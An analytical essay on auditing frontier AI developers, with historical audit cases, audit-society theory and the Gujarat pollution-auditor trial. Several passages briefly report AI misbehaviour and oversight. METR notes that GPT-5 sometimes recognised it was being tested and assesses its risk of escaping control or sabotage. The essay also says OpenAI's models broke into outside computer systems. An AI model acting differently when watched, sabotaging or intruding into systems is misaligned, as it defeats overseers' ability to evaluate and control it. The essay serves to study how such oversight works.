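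The paper counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. An audit of its developer has two parts, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". In verification, the auditor checks whether a specific claim by the developer is true, such as its stated use of computing power for training. In evaluation, the auditor measures the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company, because harm can come from a model it never releases or from poor decisions by its managers.

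Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and reports mainly on a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
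| AAL-3 | The auditor makes fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 and checks more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor has enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches models that try to break into outside computers. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the software on one model and accept the developer's word that it also covers the others. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview staff, read incident records and look at models that only employees use. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to verify that the developer had not hidden a model or altered the records.

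Like reasonable and limited assurance, these levels describe only the depth of the work, so a developer could in principle pass a deep audit against a weak safety policy. The paper acknowledges that audits need meaningful standards and proposes that auditors choose measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's own. This would avoid the circularity that Gray criticised in the Facebook assessments. But if auditors choose different criteria, readers cannot easily compare developers.

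To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay for audits, but does not settle who should pay.

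Two of the proposals draw on financial auditing. Companies already show their financial auditors confidential records under strict terms, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to deny AI auditors access. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of American listed companies, and the paper proposes a similar non-profit for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

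Audited accounts cover a year that has ended, but an AI developer may change its model within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They would combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

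The paper also calls early norms on access and disclosure "soft law" that shapes what later regulation can realistically require. The EU's sustainability rules support this, since they adopted the limited assurance that most companies were already buying.

### Private auditors or government testers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private auditors are the right choice. It notes that the industry would have to build a supply of assessors from scratch. With only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

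Brundage and colleagues reply that governments should not have to supply all the expertise and capacity themselves. Capacity is a constraint. The institute was discussing a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to conduct compulsory evaluations before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect.

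Both options have costs for the developer, and in a voluntary system only some developers may accept them. Careful developers would then pay for audits while their competitors did not, a problem that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Compulsory audits would deal with this problem, but a legislature would first have to decide what the auditors should test.

### What outside reviewers have done

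Most outside assessments of frontier AI use only public information and products. When developers give reviewers more access, they usually negotiate the terms contract by contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them.

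METR, an American non-profit, published a review of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model before release, including its written reasoning, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, escaping human control or sabotaging its developer. This conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's answers, and METR noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the review before publication, but readers cannot tell what changes, if any, resulted.

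In October 2025 METR published a different kind of review, of an Anthropic report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. This is closer to an accountant's work, because the company makes a claim and an outsider gives an opinion on it. However, Anthropic had gathered most of the evidence, and neither review set out to examine the whole company as an AAL-2 audit would.

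### What public authorities have specified

Governments have done more to encourage outside review than to define it:

| Measure | Legal force | Outside review | Criteria for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Required of signatories for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Rules on evaluators and methods, but developers define acceptable risk |
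| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose their use of it | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Not required | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Promised | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Voluntary | Promised "where appropriate" | No common risk limits |

The EU code supplements the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are separate from its high-risk rules. A signatory whose model poses "systemic risk" must have it tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by its own staff. The signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if a search turns up no qualified evaluator. The second exception reflects the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason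 not to search very hard.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits. Under the law that followed, SB 53, a large developer must publish its own safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so the law encourages outside review without requiring it. New York's law takes a similar approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

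Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

Congress has passed no comparable law. In July 2026 a member of the U.S. House of Representatives drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". But Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse that September.

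### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into outside computer systems earlier in the year, and the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord as a form of industry self-regulation, though it leaves room for future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

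The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, outside review, and oversight by independent directors. For the third layer, each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The reviewer will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An accountant could do this with something like a Type 2 SOC report, without deciding whether the controls are good enough. For example, a developer's software could operate as intended but miss an attack because it doesn't check for attacks of that kind.

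*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies later agreed on with the government. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors before writing the standards that the auditors will probably use. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, but they have no deadline for finishing the audits.

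After an executive order in June, the US government developed a framework for testing frontier models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the White House has no plans to publish the framework. Secrecy may make it harder for other developers to prepare for the tests. It also prevents customers from judging whether a pass is reassuring.

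### Accountancy firms or specialist institutes

The accord does not define who is qualified to do the reviews or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different rigour. She wants reviewers to meet minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work independently checked. Schellman sells AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but her point about the accord is correct.

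The case for using accountancy firms is the same one they make for AI assurance in general, which is that they bring experience with evidence, professional discipline and scale. They are also keen to advise on the accord. EY published Depa and colleagues' article on independent assurance two days after the signing, and in November it published guidance for company boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

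Specialist institutes such as METR know much more than accountants about how models behave and how to test them. An accountant can confirm that a developer ran its tests for dangerous abilities, but may not notice that the tests were too easy. However, the institutes are small and rely on developers for access, so one that publishes a harsh review could find it harder to get access to the next model. They also have no licence that obliges them to meet a professional standard.

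Both accounting firms and specialist auditors have conflicts of interest. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business software in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to offer Anthropic's Claude to its staff worldwide. Specialists often used to work for the developers they assess, as Brundage did.

Desai argues that the work needs both specialists and accountants, and Brundage and colleagues suggest combining their expertise through subcontracting or consortia. How the work is divided matters more than who signs the report. Specialists are better at deciding which dangers to test for and whether the tests are hard enough, while accountants are better at checking that the developer applied its controls consistently and kept honest records. If an accountancy firm leads the audit and uses the developer's list of controls as its criteria, the specialists may have little chance to point out what the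 list omits.

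## What the cases share, where they differ and why

Frontier AI developers have promised to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the audits should test. The table compares their position with the earlier cases.

| Case | Who wrote the criteria | What made the audit necessary | Who paid | What the audit tested | Who could detect a false clean report | What public authorities did later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
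| Orange Book | US Department of Defense | Government purchasing | The government | Product design and features | The government, as evaluator and customer | Moved to evaluations that vendors pay for |
| Common Criteria | Governments and vendors | Government purchasing | The vendor | Part of a product, and the process behind it | National authorities and security researchers | The EU made it part of its own law |
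| Privacy seals | The seal organisations | Nothing | The website | Mostly policy | Outside researchers, in part | The FTC gave TRUSTe a legal role, then penalised it |
| Facebook's privacy assessments | Facebook's managers | An FTC order | Facebook | Process | The FTC, if it investigated | The FTC demanded more independent evidence |
| Website certificates | Accountants and ETSI, later with browser makers | Browser makers | The certification authority | Process | Browser makers and readers of public logs | The EU limited the browser makers' power |
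| SOC 2 | The AICPA, while each company chose its controls | Large customers | The company | Process | Peer reviewers, or anyone with many reports | No general requirement |
| Sustainability reports | GRI, AccountAbility, the IAASB and others | Nothing at first, then law | The company | Selected figures, sometimes process | Anyone with independent measurements | The EU made limited assurance compulsory |
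| New York's bias audits | New York City | City law | The employer or vendor | Outcome: selection rates by group | Someone with the employer's data | The state criticised enforcement, but the test stayed the same |
| Accountancy firms' AI assurance | The firms, their clients and professional bodies | Usually nothing | The client | Mostly process | Few outsiders | Britain began to build a profession |
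| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Some large customers | The company | Process | Certification and accreditation bodies | The European Commission found it unsuitable for the AI Act |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC and its partners | Little so far | The company | Process and test results | AIUC, or an insurer after a claim | Nothing yet |
| Frontier AI developers | Mostly undecided | A voluntary accord and an EU code | Undecided | Particular models or claims | Government testers and a few institutes | Encouraged outside review but barely defined it |

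### The usual sequence and its exceptions

The most common sequence begins with customers who cannot inspect a product themselves. A profession or standards body adapts something it already has, as American accountants did when they turned a seal for online shops into criteria for certification authorities. Few companies buy the audit until a large customer or gatekeeper insists on it. Many then want the cheapest report that satisfies the requirement. Eventually an outsider exposes a failure, and the authorities that respond keep much of the existing arrangement.

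Website certificates followed this sequence closely, except that browser makers made most of the reforms. SOC 2 has reached the stage of public allegations but not the stage of regulation. Privacy seals never became a requirement for doing business. Sustainability assurance went from a voluntary purchase to a legal duty without a gatekeeper requiring it in between.

The Orange Book process started with criteria, which the customer wrote and then used in its own evaluations. New York City started with a law, but its bias audit is one of the most limited tests in the table. The FTC ordered Facebook to undergo assessments but let the company's managers write the criteria. A regulator that acts early therefore does not necessarily produce a demanding audit.

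In the best-known cases, DigiNotar, Facebook and Delve, someone other than the auditor exposed the problem. Judging auditors by these cases is somewhat unfair, because a company that quietly fixes a problem its auditor found does not make the news.

### Power: organisations change so that auditors can check them

In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, offered the broadest explanation of why audits turn into paperwork. He traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. Organisations made their work more formal so that auditors could check it, and the audits imposed values of their own, often with harmful side effects.

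An auditor can more easily check whether the storage firm's engineers hold a monthly security meeting and keep minutes than whether they think carefully about security. The firm therefore schedules the meeting, and its managers may come to treat good minutes as good security. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* argues that keeping an audit trail shapes the attitudes of the people who keep it, which helps explain why auditing continues to spread despite widespread criticism.

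The unused design documents of the Orange Book era fit this account well, and so do the template policies that many SOC 2 clients have adopted. Facebook fits less well. Its assessments produced more records but didn't change how it punished app developers.

Making work auditable can also be useful. The public logs of website certificates, for example, let Google catch Symantec's improper certificate.

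In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses three criticisms of the original argument: that it concentrated on Britain, lacked a mechanism, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they already show the effect. The last criticism also applies to the table above, since DigiNotar, Facebook and Delve are well known because something went wrong. We can use these cases to study how an audit fails, but not to estimate how often audits fail.

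### Lauren Edelman: the law absorbs what companies have built

Power's argument concerns the effects of audits on organisations. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman (not Benjamin Edelman, who studied privacy seals) describes how organisations shape the law, a process she calls legal endogeneity. Companies respond to a vague law with policies and procedures, and courts later treat those responses as what the law requires.

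The main example is the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it. Carroll Seron's review of *Working Law* (2018) sets out the stages:

1. Personnel managers, lawyers, consultants and insurers describe the law to employers as a serious and unpredictable risk.
2. They recommend visible measures, such as written policies, training and internal complaint procedures, and employers adopt them.
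3. Managers handle complaints of discrimination as personality conflicts or poor management, so fewer employees think of them as violations of their rights.
4. When an employee does sue, the employer points to its procedures. Over the years, judges go from mentioning such procedures to weighing their relevance, and finally to accepting their existence as evidence that the employer complied.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. The judges were not necessarily wrong to defer more often, because some complaint procedures may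 have worked. The researchers object to judges who inferred fairness from a procedure even when there was evidence of discrimination.

Other research suggests that this is not limited to judges. Seron describes experiments in which participants saw an employer's diversity statement together with data showing that it had failed to promote women and minorities, and still rated the employer as fair.

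According to Seron, the government devised many of the measures for its own workforce before contractors and other employers copied them. This is compatible with the theory, which does not require companies to have invented the measures. According to another review of *Working Law*, judges define compliance only in reaction to the defences that employers' lawyers bring to court. A judge who has seen the same complaint procedure in 50 cases may come to see it as normal, even if no one has tested it.

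*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied the theory to privacy, using interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at software vendors. Waldman argues that training, audits and paper trails are standing in for real protection. The Facebook assessments and the FTC commissioner's dissent in the LifeLock case are good examples. Outside privacy, the EU's adoption of limited assurance also fits the theory.

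But public authorities have sometimes refused to defer to existing audits or standards, as the Dutch telecommunications regulator did with DigiNotar's clean audits and the European Commission did with ISO/IEC 42001.

In a comment on Edelman's book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec names three conditions that encourage this kind of deference: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. All three were present when the Commission rejected 42001, so they do not guarantee deference. In the table's cases, the ability to observe results matters more. Browser makers could observe results and overruled auditors, while the FTC mostly could not and relied on PwC for years.

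### Lock-in: a better standard may cost too much to adopt

Lock-in occurs when people keep using a standard because switching would cost them more than they would gain, even if a better standard exists. Suppose 95 of a software company's 100 business customers ask for a SOC 2 report. Customers would learn more about the company's security from a new kind of report, but only five accept it. If the company buys the new report, it still has to buy the SOC 2 report or lose most of its sales. The customers have no reason to ask for the new report until more suppliers offer it.

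Several investments tie companies to SOC 2. Purchasing departments include it in their standard terms, compliance software comes with controls already matched to its criteria, and auditors have trained their staff to test those controls. An AI company that wants to sell to these departments has good reason to add AI tests to SOC 2 instead of replacing it. The AICPA and AIUC chose this approach.

None of the studies of these cases measured switching costs, so the evidence for lock-in is circumstantial. The closest evidence is about switching auditors rather than criteria. Changing financial auditors frequently is expensive because each new auditor has to spend time learning the client's books.

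Other standards clearly did not lock anyone in. The AICPA replaced SAS 70, the EU replaced the voluntary sustainability frameworks for the companies its law covers, and Apple shortened the lifetime of website certificates against the wishes of the authorities that issue them. In each case, one organisation could change the requirement for a large part of the market at once, which no single buyer can do for SOC 2.

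Lock-in therefore plausibly explains why weak criteria last, particularly where buyers are scattered, but it does not explain why they were weak to begin with. TRUSTe's criteria were weak from the start, when its members had almost nothing invested in them.

### The Gujarat trial: changing who hires and pays the auditor

Critics most often blame bad audits on the fact that the audited company pays the auditor. The table only partly supports this view. Companies paid in almost every case, so payment alone cannot explain why browser makers dealt with bad audits more effectively than the FTC did. To measure how much it matters who pays, researchers have to change the payment arrangement for some companies and leave it the same for others.

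Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the regulator.

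The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. For the treatment group, they made four changes:

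- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
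- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. The regulator did not receive these results, and they did not affect anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings at the same factories.

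Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The changes reduced these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. But 39% of auditors' particle readings in the treatment group still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

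Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the treatment group simply attracted more honest auditors. The most direct comparison subtracts the colleges' readings from the auditors'. Within the same firms, that estimate pointed in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Better reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories. A few control factories with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. Capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but it remains statistically significant at the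 5% level.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for pollution far above the limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because all the treated factories received the same package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction. Duflo and colleagues also thought the changes depended on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks.

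### Supplier audits: a smaller effect from payment alone

Evidence from a much wider range of countries suggests that who pays the auditor makes some difference by itself. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The company's staff checked whether factories that supplied multinational companies followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

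The researchers mainly compared different audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of factory characteristics that don't change. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. The average audit had 6.5 violations, so the difference is about half a violation. Auditors reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Teams with more training found more violations, and all-male teams found fewer than mixed or all-female ones.

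The study was not an experiment, and nobody repeated the audits to establish the true number of violations. A factory might have improved by the time it started paying. But buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers' interviews indicated that the decision did not depend on a factory's record. The result for returning auditors also raises a problem that changing who pays would not solve, since an auditor may become friendly with a client's managers or keep looking for the problems found last time.

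The 8% difference cannot be compared directly with the 80% reduction in Gujarat, because the studies measured different things. Still, changing only who pays auditors may achieve much less than also changing who selects them and checking their work.

### How far factory audits resemble digital ones

The auditor of a cloud service or an AI system can face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat, but the reforms are harder to copy. Auditors and colleges there used the same methods to measure the same pollutants against a numerical limit, so if one reading was 140 and the other 300, somebody had probably made a serious error or invented a number. Two SOC 2 auditors, by contrast, can disagree in good faith about whether a company's access controls are adequate.

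Back-checks should therefore work best on digital claims that someone can measure twice. A second tester could put the same questions to the online shop's chatbot, or recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the original data. This could be easier than revisiting a factory if the company has kept the tested version and its records. The second tester would also need access to confidential systems.

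Random assignment needs a supply of qualified auditors who can replace one another. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use. Frontier AI has few such auditors, and a new one might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when learning about a client is expensive.

They also expect auditors in concentrated markets to have more reason to protect their reputations, which would favour the Big Four. But they add that recent American experience shows that even very high market concentration does not keep reports reliable without oversight.

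The factories cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and could shut them down. Most AI assurance is voluntary, and the people who read the reports often have no power beyond refusing to buy. More truthful reports might still change what customers do, but the trial provides no evidence on that.

### An illustration of the auditor's incentives

A calculation with invented figures shows why the reforms work better together. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and must decide whether to report it. An adverse report has a 60% chance of losing the client, whose future fees are worth $100,000. A false clean report has a 2% chance of leading to a $500,000 penalty.

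Expected cost of honesty = 0.60 × $100,000 = $60,000

Expected cost of dishonesty = 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000

An auditor who cares only about money would sign the false report. The last column of the next table gives the value at which signing and not signing would cost the same, with the other three numbers unchanged.

| Number | Reforms that change it | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of losing the client | Let a regulator or other third party choose and pay the auditor | 10% |
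| $100,000 in fees at risk | Stop the auditor from selling the client other services, or limit how many years it can stay | About $16,700 |
| 2% chance of a penalty | Repeat some of the tests, publish the reports, or compare many reports from one auditor | 12% |
| $500,000 penalty | Raise fines, make auditors liable to relying parties, withdraw accreditation, or cut pay for inaccurate work | $3 million |

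Changing only one number by enough to make honesty cost less than dishonesty may be impractical. For example, a small audit firm could not pay a $3 million penalty. Two moderate changes can be enough. If independent assignment cuts the chance of losing the client to 20%, and repeat tests raise the chance of a penalty to 5%, honesty costs the firm $20,000 on average and dishonesty costs it $25,000.

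Real auditors also have consciences and reputations, and many would report the problem at the original figures. More importantly, the calculation applies only when an honest auditor would have to give an adverse report. In checkbox compliance, an honest auditor can give a clean report without risking fees, and none of the four reforms would change that report.
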